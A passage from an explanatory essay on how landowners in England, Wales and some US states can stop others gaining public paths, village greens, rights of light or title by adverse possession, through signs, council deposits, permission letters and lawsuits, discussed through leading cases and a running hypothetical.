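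An owner can also put a notice on land she has let, provided it does not harm the tenant's business. In a 2002 case, the High Court held that a tenant's acquiescence may bind the landowner, and that a court should not automatically treat a tenant's actions as separate from the owner's. So it may help Mrs Hale if her tenant turns walkers back, whereas Texaco's permission sign did not help its landlords in California.

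In *Godmanchester*, the House of Lords held that it can be enough for an owner to show her lack of intention at some point during the 20 years, rejecting the walkers' argument that she must show it throughout. On the walkers' reading, a notice put up in the fifth year would be useless. Lord Neuberger declined to decide how long a notice must stay up. He thought one day in 20 years could conceivably be enough in a particular case, but said the answer might well depend on the facts.

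An English owner who takes her sign down after a week may have done enough, but she cannot be sure, whereas a Massachusetts owner knows that her notice must stay up for six days. A new period of public use can also begin once the English owner's sign is gone. Lord Hope advised owners not to let 20 years pass without an overt act that challenges the public's use.

### The letter and the lease

For about 40 years, judges accepted Denning's view that an owner must make clear to the people using the path that she does not intend to dedicate it to the public. In the late 1990s, two High Court judges disagreed. Mr Justice Sullivan thought she had to do some outward act at the time but did not have to publicise it to walkers. Mr Justice Dyson thought the only question was whether the evidence showed that she lacked the intention to dedicate. On this approach, a document that no walker could have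 seen might defeat a claim. The House of Lords considered two such documents in *Godmanchester*.

One appeal concerned Monk's Pit, a flooded gravel pit in Godmanchester. The definitive map already showed a footpath along one side, and the town council wanted to add the other three to complete a circuit of the lake. The landowners were the Church Commissioners, who manage property for the Church of England. They relied on a sign and some work on the path, which the inspector found ambiguous or insufficient. But during the 20 years they had written to the local planning authority to complain about trespassing around the pit. The inspector decided this letter showed they did not intend to dedicate the path.

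The other appeal concerned a path across the Yattendon Estate in Berkshire. The estate had let the land to a farmer, who promised in the tenancy agreement to keep trespassers off and not to allow any new footpaths. One inspector rejected the claim because of an old sign on a beech tree and challenges by estate workers, but a court quashed that decision. A second inspector thought the signs were insufficient but rejected the claim because of the tenancy clause.

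The owners argued that an intention is a state of mind and that Parliament had not required anyone to communicate it. Lord Hoffmann replied that this would make the presumption almost worthless, since hardly any owner who lets people walk across her land means to give them a permanent right. Parliament had also asked for "sufficient evidence" that the owner had no such intention, which suggested something other people could perceive.

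He therefore held that the owner's intention means what the users of the path would reasonably have understood it to be, regardless of what she privately intended or what a particular walker assumed. The test is whether a reasonable user would have understood that she was trying to "disabuse" him of the idea that the path was public.

Lord Hoffmann also described how a well-advised owner could exploit the opposite rule. She could sign a declaration that she did not intend to dedicate the path, lock the document in a safe, and close the path a few years later. The 20 years would be counted back from the closure and would include the time after she signed, so a declaration nobody else had read would defeat the public's claim.

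The letter failed because walkers would not have learned of it, and it was not one of the notices to the council that section 31 provides for. The tenancy clause failed because walkers could not have read the agreement. Lord Hoffmann also doubted that signing a standard form revealed much about what the landlord or the tenant thought. The result might have been different if the farmer had kept his promise, since Lord Scott accepted that regularly challenging walkers might be enough.

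All five judges agreed that the decisions should be overturned. They sent both cases back rather than declare the paths public, partly because the owners might have brought more evidence if they had known that their private documents would not count.

The owners had one good point, which was that section 31 lets an owner protect herself by writing to the council, even though few walkers will ever see what she writes. Lord Hoffmann answered that a notice to the council is second best, available only when somebody has removed the sign, and that groups such as the Ramblers' Association know where to look for it. His answer is fair for the letter about a torn-down sign, but weaker for maps and declarations, which an owner can lodge without ever having put up a sign. Lord Neuberger gave a better answer, that the council has to keep the papers and let the public inspect them. A walker can therefore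 find out the owner's position, which was not possible when it appeared only in a clause of a farmer's lease.

### Maps, statements and declarations

Under section 31(6), Mrs Hale can deposit a map of her land with the council and a statement of which ways across it, if any, she admits are highways. She can later lodge a declaration that she has dedicated no other ways as highways since the deposit. The declaration is sufficient evidence that she did not intend to dedicate any other way, unless someone proves otherwise. She or a later owner must lodge further declarations to keep this protection.

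In England, a landowner has 20 years from the deposit to lodge the first declaration, and 20 years from each declaration to lodge the next. In Wales the limit is ten years, and she must make a statutory declaration, which is a formal statement before someone such as a solicitor. These periods still applied in July 2026. The official text of the *Highways Act 1980*, updated to 10 August, lists other amendments not yet in force, so owners should check it before they file.

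Mrs Hale should lodge her declaration on a later day than her statement, because the environment department, Defra, advises in its *Guidance to Commons Registration Authorities in England on Sections 15A to 15C* (2016) that the declaration must come later to be effective. The declaration says that she has dedicated no path since the statement, so one lodged the same day would cover almost no time. Defra corrected its earlier guidance on this point, and Suffolk County Council's *Landowner deposits under section 31(6) of the Highways Act 1980* dates the correction to January 2014. An owner who filed both papers together before then may wrongly believe that she is protected.

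The procedure suits large estates. Lord Neuberger observed that it can protect an owner against paths she does not know people are using, whereas she can put a sign only on a path she knows about. Lancashire County Council's *Take action to prevent a public right of way coming into existence* points out that owners also avoid the expense of fencing while people go on using the paths.

Councils publish deposits on their websites and email anyone who has asked for alerts. From October 2013 they also had to put up a notice on the land, but *The Commons (Registration of Town or Village Greens) and Dedicated Highways* (2016), a set of regulations in force since 1 December 2016, ended that requirement. An owner can therefore protect her land without telling the villagers, whom Denning called "the persons to tell", and they may never hear of the deposit unless they watch the register.

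She also has to keep track of when her next declaration is due, because Suffolk County Council does not remind owners. In 2013 Parliament doubled the English interval from 10 years to 20, which reduced the paperwork but removed the margin for error, since the public can gain a path through 20 years of use. A Welsh owner who is a year late has let only 11 years pass, while an English owner who is a year late has let 21 pass. If people have walked the path throughout and she has done nothing else to oppose them, they may already have gained the right to use it.

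Councils differ in how they explain the timing. Suppose an owner deposits her statement in 2014, lodges a declaration in 2015 and files nothing more. According to Staffordshire County Council's *Landowner and Highways Statements and Declarations*, a declaration is valid for 20 years, and the public would need another 20 years of use after it expires, so no path could arise before 2055. But the Planning Inspectorate took the documents to cover the time between the deposit and the first declaration, or between one declaration and the next. That would protect this owner only for 2014 and 2015, and the public could complete 20 years of use in 2035. The Inspectorate's view fits section 31(6) better, because the owner declares what she has done since the last filing and makes no promise about the future. She should therefore renew by 2035.

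### Two deposits, four years apart

Suppose again that people have walked across Mrs Hale's field since 1 January 1990 and she has put up no signs. In one case she deposits a map and statement on 1 June 2008, and in the other on 1 June 2012.

Both deposits came before the rules changed in 2013. The *Growth and Infrastructure Act 2013 (Commencement No. 3 and Savings) Order 2013* left applications made before 1 October 2013 under the old rules, so the safe course is for the landowner to lodge her first declaration within ten years of the deposit. She does this on 1 June 2017 in the first version and on 1 June 2021 in the second. She then has 20 years to lodge the next one, until 2037 or 2041. On 1 June 2025 she locks the gate, and the walkers claim a public path.

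The 2008 deposit protects her. By then people had walked the path for only 18 years and five months. If they instead count back from when the gate was locked, their 20 years run from 2005 to 2025, but her declaration shows that from 2008 to 2017 she did not intend to dedicate the path.

By the time of the 2012 deposit, people had already walked the path for more than 22 years. The outcome now depends on whether a deposit itself brings the public's right into question, which Lord Hoffmann left open in *Godmanchester*.

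| What brings the right into question | Deposit in 2008 | Deposit in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The deposit | No path: only 18 years of use before it | Public path: unopposed use from 1992 to 2012 |
| Only the locked gate in 2025 | No path: the declaration covers 2008 to 2017 | No path under section 31: the declaration covers 2012 to 2021 |

If the deposit does not count as a challenge, an owner who is two years too late can still defeat a statutory claim by filing her papers, waiting, and then locking the gate. The walkers would have to argue under the common law that she or an earlier owner had actually dedicated the path.

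Lord Hoffmann thought that such documents would "probably" bring the right into question, because their purpose is to tell the public that the owner acknowledges no right of way. Lord Hope went further, saying that lodging the documents may come too late if the owner has done nothing in the 20 years before the day she lodges them. Lord Scott, however, thought that the acts that challenge the public's right need not be the same as those that show a lack of intention to dedicate the path.

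Suffolk County Council and the Open Spaces Society both treat a valid deposit as a challenge. The society's *Highway statements in England* advises people to apply to have any unrecorded path recorded when they learn of a deposit. City of York Council tells owners that a deposit does not act retrospectively.

In *Fairey*, which supports the opposing argument, Dyson read Denning's test as requiring a challenge that at least some of the path's users are likely to hear about. He held that a landowner's letter to a government department did not meet this test, even though the department had passed the letter to the county council. A deposit is easier to find than that letter, but since 2016 there has been no notice on the path to alert walkers to it.

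Lord Hoffmann's tentative answer, that a deposit is a challenge, is still the better one. Otherwise, Mrs Hale could wait until the public had completed 20 years of use, quietly file her papers with the council, and lock the gate once her declaration covered part of the period. That is almost exactly what he said a landowner could not do with a declaration kept in a safe.

### Village greens

People who roam all over Mrs Hale's field cannot gain a path, because they do not follow a definite route. But if local people use the field for recreation for 20 years, they may be able to register it as a village green, as the villagers did in *Sunningwell*. Section 31 papers do not prevent this.

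Since October 2013, section 15A of the Commons Act 2006 has given owners in England a separate way to protect land from registration as a town or village green. An owner deposits a map and a "landowner statement" with the council, which ends any period of recreational use as of right on that land. The owner doesn't have to follow it with a declaration, but a new period can begin straight away, so Defra advises owners to make another deposit within 20 years. The Welsh Government's *Guidance to Commons Registration Authorities in Wales on Sections 15A to 15C* (2021) describes landowner statements in Wales.

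A landowner statement can defeat people who have already completed their 20 years if they are slow to respond. Suppose children have played on the field since 1990 and Mrs Hale deposits a statement on 1 June 2026. Local people then have one year to apply for registration. If nobody applies by June 2027, their 36 years of use no longer count and they must start again. Users of a path have no such deadline and can rely on 20 years of use before a deposit even if they claim much later.

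Because the deadline is so short, the council must post a notice at an obvious entrance to the land for at least 60 days, ten times as long as a landowner in Massachusetts must post one. If someone tears the notice down after a week, the council has still legally complied, provided it was not at fault. People who use the field only in summer could miss a notice posted in November.

The year also stops running while certain planning events, such as the first publicity for a planning application on the land, prevent anyone from applying to register a green. If this happens with six months left, those six months start only when the bar ends, for example because the developer withdraws the application. If the developer gets permission and builds, local people may never get another chance, so they have good reason to apply as soon as they see the notice instead of waiting to learn the owner's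 plans.

### An imaginary wall

A window can gain a legal right to light after 20 years under the Prescription Act 1832. Mrs Hale cannot prevent this with a sign, because Mr Price does nothing on her land to get daylight through his kitchen window. He can agree in writing that he has the light only by her consent. If he refuses, she has to block the light for a year without his challenging it. Before 1959, she would have had to put up a wall or screen, which was expensive and might need planning permission.

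The Rights of Light Act 1959 lets her register a light obstruction notice with the local authority instead. She describes the position and size of an imaginary screen on her land, and for one year the law treats the screen as if it were blocking the light. If Mr Price does nothing during that year, he must start his 20 years again.

Suppose he put in the window in January 2008 and she registers a notice in January 2020. He has had only 12 years of light, so he would lose if he sued, and he cannot begin a new period until January 2021. If he already had 20 years, he could go to court during the year and have the notice cancelled, just as he could have sued over a real wall. The Act also lets him sue after only 19 years of light, because for this purpose it treats his use as having begun a year earlier.

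Before Mrs Hale can register the notice, she needs a certificate from the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, confirming that the people likely to be affected have had adequate notice. In an urgent case she can get a temporary certificate. Mr Price will therefore normally hear about the imaginary wall outside his kitchen, but the people who cross her field every day may never learn of the papers that stop their path from becoming public.

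## Stopping an occupier: demand letters, re-entry, lawsuits and unrequested permission

A sign, or a map lodged with the council, can stop people from gaining a right to walk across Mrs Hale's land, but neither does much to stop Mr Price from gaining the strip he has fenced off for his vegetables. He is claiming the land itself, and he can gain it even if she has told him to leave every week since he fenced it.

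His claim depends on the time limit for lawsuits, whereas a right of way would depend on her acquiescence. Under section 15 of the Limitation Act 1980, an owner in England and Wales has 12 years to sue someone in adverse possession for the return of the land. If Mr Price put up his fence in January 2010 and nobody has registered the title to the strip, Mrs Hale had until January 2022 to sue. Telling him to leave does not count as suing and does not extend the deadline.

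Owners of registered land have had better protection since October 2003. To gain title, a squatter must occupy the land for ten years and then apply to HM Land Registry, which notifies the owner. The owner can usually defeat the application by objecting and then evicting the squatter within two years. There are exceptions, including one for a neighbour who reasonably believed for ten years that he owned a strip along the boundary.

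In the Court of Appeal's *Markfield Investments Ltd v Evans* (2000), Lord Justice Simon Brown listed four ways in which adverse possession can end before the owner runs out of time:

- the occupier leaves;
- the occupier acknowledges the owner's title in writing;
- the owner grants the occupier a tenancy or a licence;
- the owner physically re-enters the land.

Mr Price decides whether to leave or sign anything, but Mrs Hale can take the strip back, give him permission to be there, or sue him before the limitation period ends.

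### Demand letters

An owner who relies on a solicitor's letter to stop an occupier can lose the property. Estates Gazette's *Mount Carmel Investments Ltd v Smee and another* reports a case that lawyers usually call *Mount Carmel v Peter Thurlow*. A succession of squatters had occupied a property in a Kensington mews since October 1970. In January 1981 the owner's solicitors told the occupiers at the time to leave by 28 February. The occupiers' solicitors replied that the owner had no right to the property. The owner issued its writ on 28 February 1983, exactly two years after the deadline in the letter and about four months after the 12-year limitation period had ended.

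The owner still had 21 months to sue when the solicitors wrote their letter, but the Court of Appeal held in 1988 that the letter had made no difference. Lord Justice Nicholls said that nobody "would think that a householder ceases to be in possession of his house" because he has received a demand to quit. The trial judge had awarded the owner damages for trespass from January 1981 to October 1982, but the appeal judges reversed that award because the owner had lost its right to damages along with its title.

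A demand can help indirectly if the occupier admits the owner's title in a written reply. A spoken admission is not enough. In *J A Pye and Another v Graham and Another*, which reached the High Court in 2000, farmers had kept using land after their grazing licence ended and the owner refused to renew it. According to Estates Gazette, the judge accepted that a squatter who orally asks for a licence or tenancy remains in adverse possession.

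The owner in *Pye* had also taken formal steps short of suing for the land. In August 1997 it applied to the Land Registry to remove the cautions (entries warning of another person's claim), and in April 1998 it went to court to have them cancelled. The judge held that only its action for possession, in January 1999, could stop the 12-year period. All three steps were too late anyway, because he found that the period had begun at the end of August 1984.

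### Taking the land back

An owner who goes onto the land stops the occupier's claim only if doing so ends the occupier's control of it. In *Zarb v Parry* (2011), the Zarbs and the Parrys disputed an 890-square-foot strip in the Parrys' garden. A previous owner of the Zarbs' house had sold part of his garden in 1992. Everyone next door had since treated a hedge as the boundary, but the plan attached to the sale put it elsewhere.

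When the Zarbs entered the strip in 2007, they removed a post and wire fence, cut down an elder and began building a new fence several feet inside the hedge, according to *Land*, the Law Gazette's report of the appeal. The Parrys interrupted them, and after a confrontation the Zarbs gave up. The county court later agreed with the Zarbs about the plan, but they still lost the strip, because the Parrys and their predecessors had possessed it for more than ten years and the Parrys reasonably believed they owned it.

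The Court of Appeal held that the Zarbs had not interrupted that possession. An owner can retake land very quickly, perhaps while the occupier is out walking or shopping, so the judges insisted that the owner must actually end the occupier's exclusive possession. Estates Gazette's *Zarb and another v Parry and another* notes that planting stakes or taking other symbolic steps was not enough. The judges called the attack on the elder "little more than a spiteful act".

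On this reasoning, the Zarbs would probably have succeeded if they had finished their fence before the Parrys noticed. The rule is coherent because it depends on who actually controlled the strip, but an owner who backs down from a quarrel fares worse under it than one who puts up a fence while the neighbours are out.

Less determined visits by the owner do even less to stop a claim. In another English appeal, reported by Estates Gazette, an owner had inspected land with a view to selling it or putting up a boundary fence, and the court held that this did not break the occupier's possession. The Wisconsin Legislature's annotated statutes likewise record a ruling that an owner's casual re-entry does not defeat a claim. In *Dobson v Unsted* (2026), neighbours in Dorking had mowed, raked and scarified a tiny triangle of lawn for more than ten years before the legal owners put a garden gnome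 on it to reclaim it. According to CMS's *Updated court guidance on how to establish adverse possession*, the attempt failed and the Upper Tribunal held that the neighbours could register the triangle as theirs.

In California, an owner who relies on entering the land must also sue. Under the California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 320* (2017), which dates from 1872, an entry is not "sufficient or valid as a claim" unless the owner sues within one year of making it and within five years of the date when her right to enter arose. The code as published in 2026 has the same wording.

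Suppose the yard is in Sacramento and Mr Price put up his fence in January 2020. If Mrs Hale steps over it in March 2021 and claims the strip, she must sue by March 2022 for that entry to count. If she waits until November 2024 to enter, she has only until January 2025 to sue, because entry does not extend the five years. If she pulls the fence down and keeps him out, she presumably does not need section 320, because he can no longer show five years of continuous possession.

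A claimant in California must also have paid all the taxes assessed on the land during those five years, according to Harvard Law School's property casebook. This can protect an owner who never noticed the fence.

### Suing and then giving up

A lawsuit protects an owner who pursues it. If she sues in the eleventh year, the occupier cannot defeat her claim by arguing that the twelfth year ended before the trial. In *Markfield*, by contrast, the owner sued but then stopped pursuing the case.

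The property was a house called Riverside at Restronguet, near Falmouth in Cornwall. Evans said she had lived there since the summer of 1977, at first with someone else. Lym Limited, which owned the house, sued her on 7 August 1990. The court dismissed the case on 5 January 1999 because Lym had not pursued it. Markfield, which had taken over Lym's title, began a new action that July.

Markfield argued that the first lawsuit was equivalent to re-entering the land, so the eight and a half years it lasted should not count in Evans's favour. If that was right, Evans had to show that she had been there continuously since before August 1978, but Lym said it had removed trespassers that year and found the house empty on three visits in 1979. If the lawsuit did not count as re-entry, she could rely on the 12 years up to July 1999, provided that Lym's clearance work in the garden in 1990 had not ended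 her exclusive occupation.

The Court of Appeal ruled for Evans. Simon Brown said that a court must look at the time that passed before the action it is deciding, and that a writ in an earlier action is no more relevant than a letter demanding possession. Otherwise, an owner could defeat every squatter by issuing a writ once every 12 years and doing nothing else. Estates Gazette reports a later decision applying the same rule to a case that had been permanently halted (stayed) by a court. The judges there accepted that a squatter could in principle acknowledge the owner's title in his court papers, so an abandoned lawsuit may occasionally help the owner.

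Louisiana likewise disregards a suit that the owner abandons or voluntarily dismisses, whereas Justinian let owners resume one decades later.

The decision seems right, even though Evans may well have known throughout the 1990s that Lym wanted the house back. By 1999 the parties were arguing about whether the house had been empty 20 years earlier, and time limits exist to spare courts that kind of question.

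An owner who sues in time and wins gets a further period to enforce the judgment. In *BP Properties Ltd v Buckler* (1987), Lord Justice Dillon held in the Court of Appeal that this period was 12 years from the judgment under the Limitation Act 1939. The owner in that case let nearly all 12 years pass, then tried a step that English judges had not considered before.

### The letter to Mrs Buckler

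An owner can announce permission to people who never asked for it. In *Buckler*, the owner gave it to a woman who believed the house was already hers.

Frederick Buckler, the tenant of Great House Farm near Penarth in South Wales, last paid rent in 1953, and his tenancy ended in February 1955. The landlords obtained a court order and took back the fields that July, but they left the family in the farmhouse. Buckler's wife, Mary, had recently left hospital after losing a leg and strongly objected to moving out, and there was apparently a fear that she might attempt suicide.

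Mrs Buckler later came to believe she owned the farm through her grandfather. She refused a tenancy and an offer of another home. The landlords' advisers visited from time to time to assert their client's title, mistakenly thinking that this stopped the limitation period. The 1939 Act expressly provided that neither a formal entry nor a "continual or other claim" would preserve an owner's right to sue.

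In December 1962 the landlords obtained a second order for possession. Nobody tried to enforce it until 1974, by which time Mr Buckler had died and the farm had been sold to a BP pension trust. A judge allowed the trust to send in the bailiffs from the end of October. Local newspapers, with some support from television, then took up the case of an elderly widow in a wheelchair whose cottage was to make way for executive houses.

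On 31 October the trust wrote that it had called off the bailiffs and was selling the farm to BP Properties. The same day, BP Properties wrote that Mrs Buckler could live in the house, with its garden, rent free for the rest of her life. She neither accepted nor refused the offer, and her solicitors advised her to do nothing while the 12 years from the 1962 order ran out. She stayed until she died in March 1983. BP Properties then sought possession from her son, who claimed that the family had gained the house by adverse possession.

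Dillon held that from the time she received the letters, Mrs Buckler had been living there with the company's permission, "whether she liked it or not". He thought it would be artificial to say that she had accepted the offer or given anything in return for it, but he did not think her private beliefs could settle the matter. Unless she rejected the offer, the company had to treat her as having permission to be there, and could not evict her without first withdrawing that permission. Her possession was therefore no longer adverse, and her son lost the case.

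In Dillon's view, the family had been in adverse possession since February 1955, so BP Properties' title survived only because the landlords had sued in 1962. When the letters arrived, the order from that case had less than six weeks left to run. The company kept its title without evicting the family, which would have been a public relations disaster.

### Should one side be able to change the relationship?

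The best argument for the decision is that the owner has told the occupier to stay if she wishes. The 12 years run against an owner who could sue for possession and does not. An owner who has promised not to evict someone cannot fairly do so until the owner withdraws the promise and gives the occupier reasonable time to leave. Until then, the owner has no immediate right to possession, so the period does not run. This also explains why, oddly, an owner can stop the period by writing "stay as long as you like" but not by writing "leave by Friday". Only the permission changes when the owner may evict the occupier.

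The permission also benefited Mrs Buckler. She had lived for years under a court order that the owner could have enforced, and she lived in the house rent-free for the last eight years of her life.

But the owner can change the relationship without the occupier's agreement and without giving up much. Suppose Mrs Hale writes to Mr Price in January 2021, in the eleventh year of his possession, and says that he may keep the vegetable patch for now. If he does not reply, his 11 years no longer count. She can withdraw the permission in 2023, and if he stays, he must start another 12 years. She can then write again in 2034, before that period ends. Dillon left open whether BP Properties could have withdrawn its promise during Mrs Buckler's lifetime, since she had paid nothing for it, but Mrs Hale can plainly withdraw her permission because she gave it only "for now".

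Dillon recognised that an owner who did not want the "obloquy" of evicting someone might use such letters to keep a title alive for many years. He acknowledged the argument that this defeated the policy of the 1939 Act, which had stopped owners from protecting themselves with formal visits and repeated claims, but he never really answered it. In *Markfield*, Simon Brown refused to let an owner preserve a title by issuing a writ every 12 years, but he included a one-sided licence among the things that end adverse possession. An owner can therefore preserve her title with a friendly letter, even though a much more expensive lawsuit would not preserve it if she abandoned it.

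The letter also puts the burden of responding on the occupier. Mrs Buckler kept quiet and lost her claim. Dillon said the result might have been different if she had promptly told the company that she rejected its offer and still claimed to own the house. But in November 1974 the company could still have asked for the bailiffs, so she might have lost her home within weeks if she had protested.

Some judges avoid the difficulty by treating continued occupation or use as acceptance. Estates Gazette quotes a 1996 New South Wales decision, *O'Mara v Gascoigne*, in which the judge said that "acting on leave volunteered is as much an acceptance of it" as acting on requested permission. This reasoning makes sense if a person comes onto the land because of the invitation, but it is much less convincing if she was already living there and would have stayed without the letter.

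### *Smith v Molyneaux*: permission by implication

The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries and British territories, returned to the question in *Smith (Personal Representative of Hugh Smith (Deceased)) and others v Molyneaux* (2016), a case from the British Virgin Islands. The Smith family had given Victoria Cameron permission to live on and farm their land until they wanted to develop it, in return for some of the produce. Mr Molyneaux moved there in about 1956 and later married her. Her permission ended when she died in August 1992, and he stayed on. The family had 12 years to sue him but did not do so until April 2007.

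Leroy Smith testified that he had told Mr Molyneaux several times after 1992 that he would have to leave when the family was ready to build. He admitted that he had never said Mr Molyneaux had permission to stay. Mr Molyneaux denied that they had met before 2007. The trial judge preferred the Smiths' evidence, but the Eastern Caribbean Court of Appeal reversed his decision, partly because Mr Molyneaux had never acknowledged any permission.

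The Privy Council restored the trial judge's result. Dame Mary Arden said that permission can be effective even if the occupier does not acknowledge it, and that telling Mr Molyneaux he must go when building began necessarily implied that he could stay until then. The Smiths had taken "positive, overt steps" to make sure he knew about their plans, rather than simply leaving him alone.

The decision is weaker support for *Buckler* than it first appears, because nobody argued that *Buckler* was wrong. Nobody had cited it in the court below, and when the judges raised it, both sides accepted that its principle applied. Anderson, writing about the case, suggests that Scottish law may treat one-sided permission differently.

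The House of Lords had also said in *Pye* in 2002 that the squatter's intention to possess is what matters, and that it was "heretical and wrong" to make his possession depend on the owner's intentions. The Privy Council explained that this was about a different doctrine, under which some judges had treated a squatter as having the owner's permission merely because he was not interfering with her plans for the land, even if she had never told him anything. Parliament and the courts had since rejected that doctrine, but an owner could still actually give permission, by words or conduct.

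This distinction is sound but can be hard to apply. The letter in *Mount Carmel* gave the squatters until 28 February to leave. If "you must go when we build" implies permission to stay until then, someone could argue that "you must go by 28 February" does too, which would have given the owner another 12 years. The Court of Appeal did not treat the letter that way. A short deadline is normally a threat to sue, whereas Leroy Smith seemed content for Mr Molyneaux to stay for years. Still, an occupier may find it hard to tell which kind of message he has received.

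Permission is easier to infer when the occupier wants something from the owner. Maitland Chambers' *Colin Dawson Windows Ltd v (1) King's Lynn & West Norfolk Borough Council* (2005) describes a company that occupied land while negotiating to buy it. The Court of Appeal held that a reasonable person would have concluded that the company could stay only while the negotiations continued, so the company could not prove 12 years of adverse possession. An owner's silence does not amount to permission. In *Zarb*, the judges said that an owner's conduct had to show that he had given permission, not merely be consistent with his having done so.

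### "Just enjoy the land"

American judges have disagreed about whether permission can defeat a claim that is already under way. *Jones v. Miles* (2008), decided by the North Carolina Court of Appeals, concerned a driveway and some shrubs that extended onto a neighbour's land in Henderson County. The Joneses had bought their house in 1981, and the state requires 20 years of adverse possession. In April 1992 they had the land surveyed and discovered the encroachment. Mr Jones wrongly thought they already owned the disputed tenth of an acre, but they decided to "do the right thing" and offered to buy it.

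The neighbours, Mr and Mrs Thomas, refused to sell. They said their property was a gift from God and that they had promised never to sell part of it without selling the whole. They told the Joneses to "just enjoy the land" and not to worry. Nobody mentioned the matter again until 2004, when the Joneses put up a fence and a "No Trespass" sign.

Two of the three judges held that the 1992 conversation had ended the adverse possession after 11 years. An occupier could preserve a claim by rejecting the permission or doing something to show the owner that he still claimed the land, but the Joneses had done neither for 12 years. The majority cited a 2001 Colorado decision and a New Hampshire case in which an owner gave temporary permission after 19 of the required 20 years. The New Hampshire occupier did nothing to contradict the permission and lost.

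Judge Tyson dissented. He relied on a North Carolina treatise for the rule that permission given after adverse use has begun does not destroy the use's hostility, meaning its character as a claim against the owner. In his view, once the owner knows about the claim, she has to take "physical or legal action" to stop the period. He also cited cases from Alabama and South Carolina holding that creating a life estate, a right to land for someone's lifetime, does not suspend a period already running.

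He had a good point about the facts. The Joneses had told the Thomases in that same conversation that they believed the land was theirs, so it seems a little harsh to require them to repeat it. But Mr Jones admitted he understood that the Joneses had permission to keep using the driveway. In that respect, the case for ending their adverse possession was stronger than the case against Mrs Buckler, who had never accepted anything.

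In *Hinman v. Cornett* (2024), the Supreme Court of North Carolina later described the *Jones* rule without disapproving of it, but refused to extend it to an owner's silence. The Cornetts had built carports, a fence and a garden on a strip beside their drive that they believed was theirs. A former neighbour had been "fine with" their use of the driveway, and nobody had complained about the rest. The court held that this did not establish permission, since the neighbour might also have thought the strip belonged to the Cornetts, and it left the claim for a jury. Tyson had dissented in the lower court in this case too, but this time he relied on *Jones* to argue that permission had stopped the period.

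In California, unrequested permission protects an owner against an easement only if she uses the statutory notice or sign.

The North Carolina rule is better than the English one because it makes clear how an occupier can preserve a claim. If Mr Price answers Mrs Hale's letter by saying that he does not need her permission because the strip is his, she knows she has to sue. If he says nothing, she can reasonably assume he is content to stay as her guest. In England, an occupier who sends the same reply can rely only on Dillon's remark that it "may" make a difference. Both rules are hard on an occupier who does not realise that he needs to answer a friendly letter.

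### Permission from the wrong person

An owner's permission can defeat a claim, but permission from a neighbour who does not own the land cannot, at least in England. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Upper Tribunal ruling serves as a reminder of key principles* describes *Crofts v Welsh*, decided in 2026. Valerie Welsh had used a field south of her farmhouse since the mid-1980s. It looked like a single field but consisted of three titles. She had already gained two by adverse possession, and the dispute was about the third, which the Land Registry still listed under the names of John Crofts's late parents.

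Ms Welsh had put a metal gate on the field, locked it and kept the only key. At about that time she told David Pope, whose family had sold her the farmhouse, that she was keeping horses in the field, and he replied that he was "not bothered". Mr Crofts argued that she had therefore been using the field with permission. He also said he had entered the land several times by climbing fences or walking through the brambles.

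The first tribunal held that the locked gate showed possession and an intention to possess. It doubted that the exchange with Mr Pope amounted to consent, but said that even if it did, the Popes could not consent to the use of land they did not own. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the appeal and held that a third party's permission does not defeat a claim. The law firm adds that this rule would not apply to permission from someone acting as the owner's agent.

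Mrs Buckler's son had similarly argued that the wrong company had given permission, because BP Properties wrote its letter in October 1974 but did not become the owner until May 1975. Dillon dismissed this as a technical point, because BP Properties had agreed to buy the farm when it wrote. The Popes had no comparable connection with the Crofts family's land.

In Wisconsin, permission from the wrong person can matter for another reason. According to Justia's *Wilcox v. Estate of Hines* (2014), the Somas used a strip between their property and a lake. They said they did not own it, and got permission to improve it from an organisation they wrongly believed was the owner. The Wilcoxes later relied on the Somas' years of use in their own claim. The state's court of appeals, much like the English tribunals, considered permission from a non-owner irrelevant.

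The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed that decision. The state's statute requires an occupier to intend to claim ownership, and people who deny owning the land and ask permission to use it lack that intent. Harvard Law School's *Adverse possession denied when permission was mistakenly sought from non-owner* (2016) reports that the Somas' request defeated their claim even though they had no permission from the true owner.

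English law asks whether the occupier intended to possess the land and keep others out. She can intend this without believing or claiming that she owns it. Ms Welsh's lock was good evidence of that intention, whatever Mr Pope had said. An owner in England should check the title plan before sending a letter giving permission. If the strip where Mr Price grows beans belongs to the neighbour on the other side, Mrs Hale's permission will not stop his 12 years from running against that neighbour.

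## English courts on signs, 2002 to 2026: when an ignored notice is enough

An English owner can stop a neighbour from gaining a right of way or a right to park by putting up a clear sign, even if the neighbour ignores it every day for 20 years. The Court of Appeal settled this in *Winterburn* in 2016. In 2002, a High Court judge had suggested that owners must do much more. Since *Winterburn*, most disputes have been about which signs are clear enough.

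### Doing "everything"

The more demanding test comes from *Smith v Brudenell-Bruce* (2002), the case about the cottage owner who used a track to a forest. Mr Justice Pumfrey said that use stops being as of right once a reasonable person in the claimant's position would see that the owner continues to object and is prepared to block the way or sue. He added that an owner makes the use contentious by "doing everything, consistent with his means" and in proportion to the use, to contest and try to stop it.

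On this test, the sign on Mrs Hale's gatepost would protect her only if she was ready to follow it with a padlock or a lawsuit. The test's reference to the owner's means is also awkward, because a rich estate might have to sue where a pensioner could stop at a letter, although both would make the objection equally clear to the person crossing the land. Judge Waksman left that phrase out when he restated the law in a 2010 case about Warneford Meadow in Oxford. He found it hard to see why owners should be excused from putting people on notice just because they could not afford it. The Upper Tribunal's *Adam Thomas Nicholson & Anor v Ian Reginald Hale & Anor* (2024) quotes his judgment at length.

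Pumfrey did not need the test to decide the case, because the estate had raised no objection between 1975 and 1998 and the cottage owner would have won under any version of the law. But according to Mondaq, the tribunal that first heard *Winterburn* treated his words as a minimum that every owner had to meet.

### Torn-down signs in Weymouth

In *Taylor v Betterment* (2012), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether signs counted when many people never saw them. The land was 46 acres of former pasture in Weymouth, crossed by two public footpaths and named in the High Court's *Betterment Properties (Weymouth) Limited v Dorset County Council* (2010) as Markham and Little Francis. Local people had walked dogs and played games off the paths, and the land had been registered as a village green. Betterment, the owner, applied to have it removed from the register.

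Until about 1984, the Curtis family, who then owned the land, kept putting up signs saying it was private or telling people to keep out. Some local people kept vandalising or removing them. Mr Justice Morgan held that the signs had nevertheless made the recreational use contentious until at least 1984, so the villagers could not show 20 years of use as of right. The Court of Appeal agreed.

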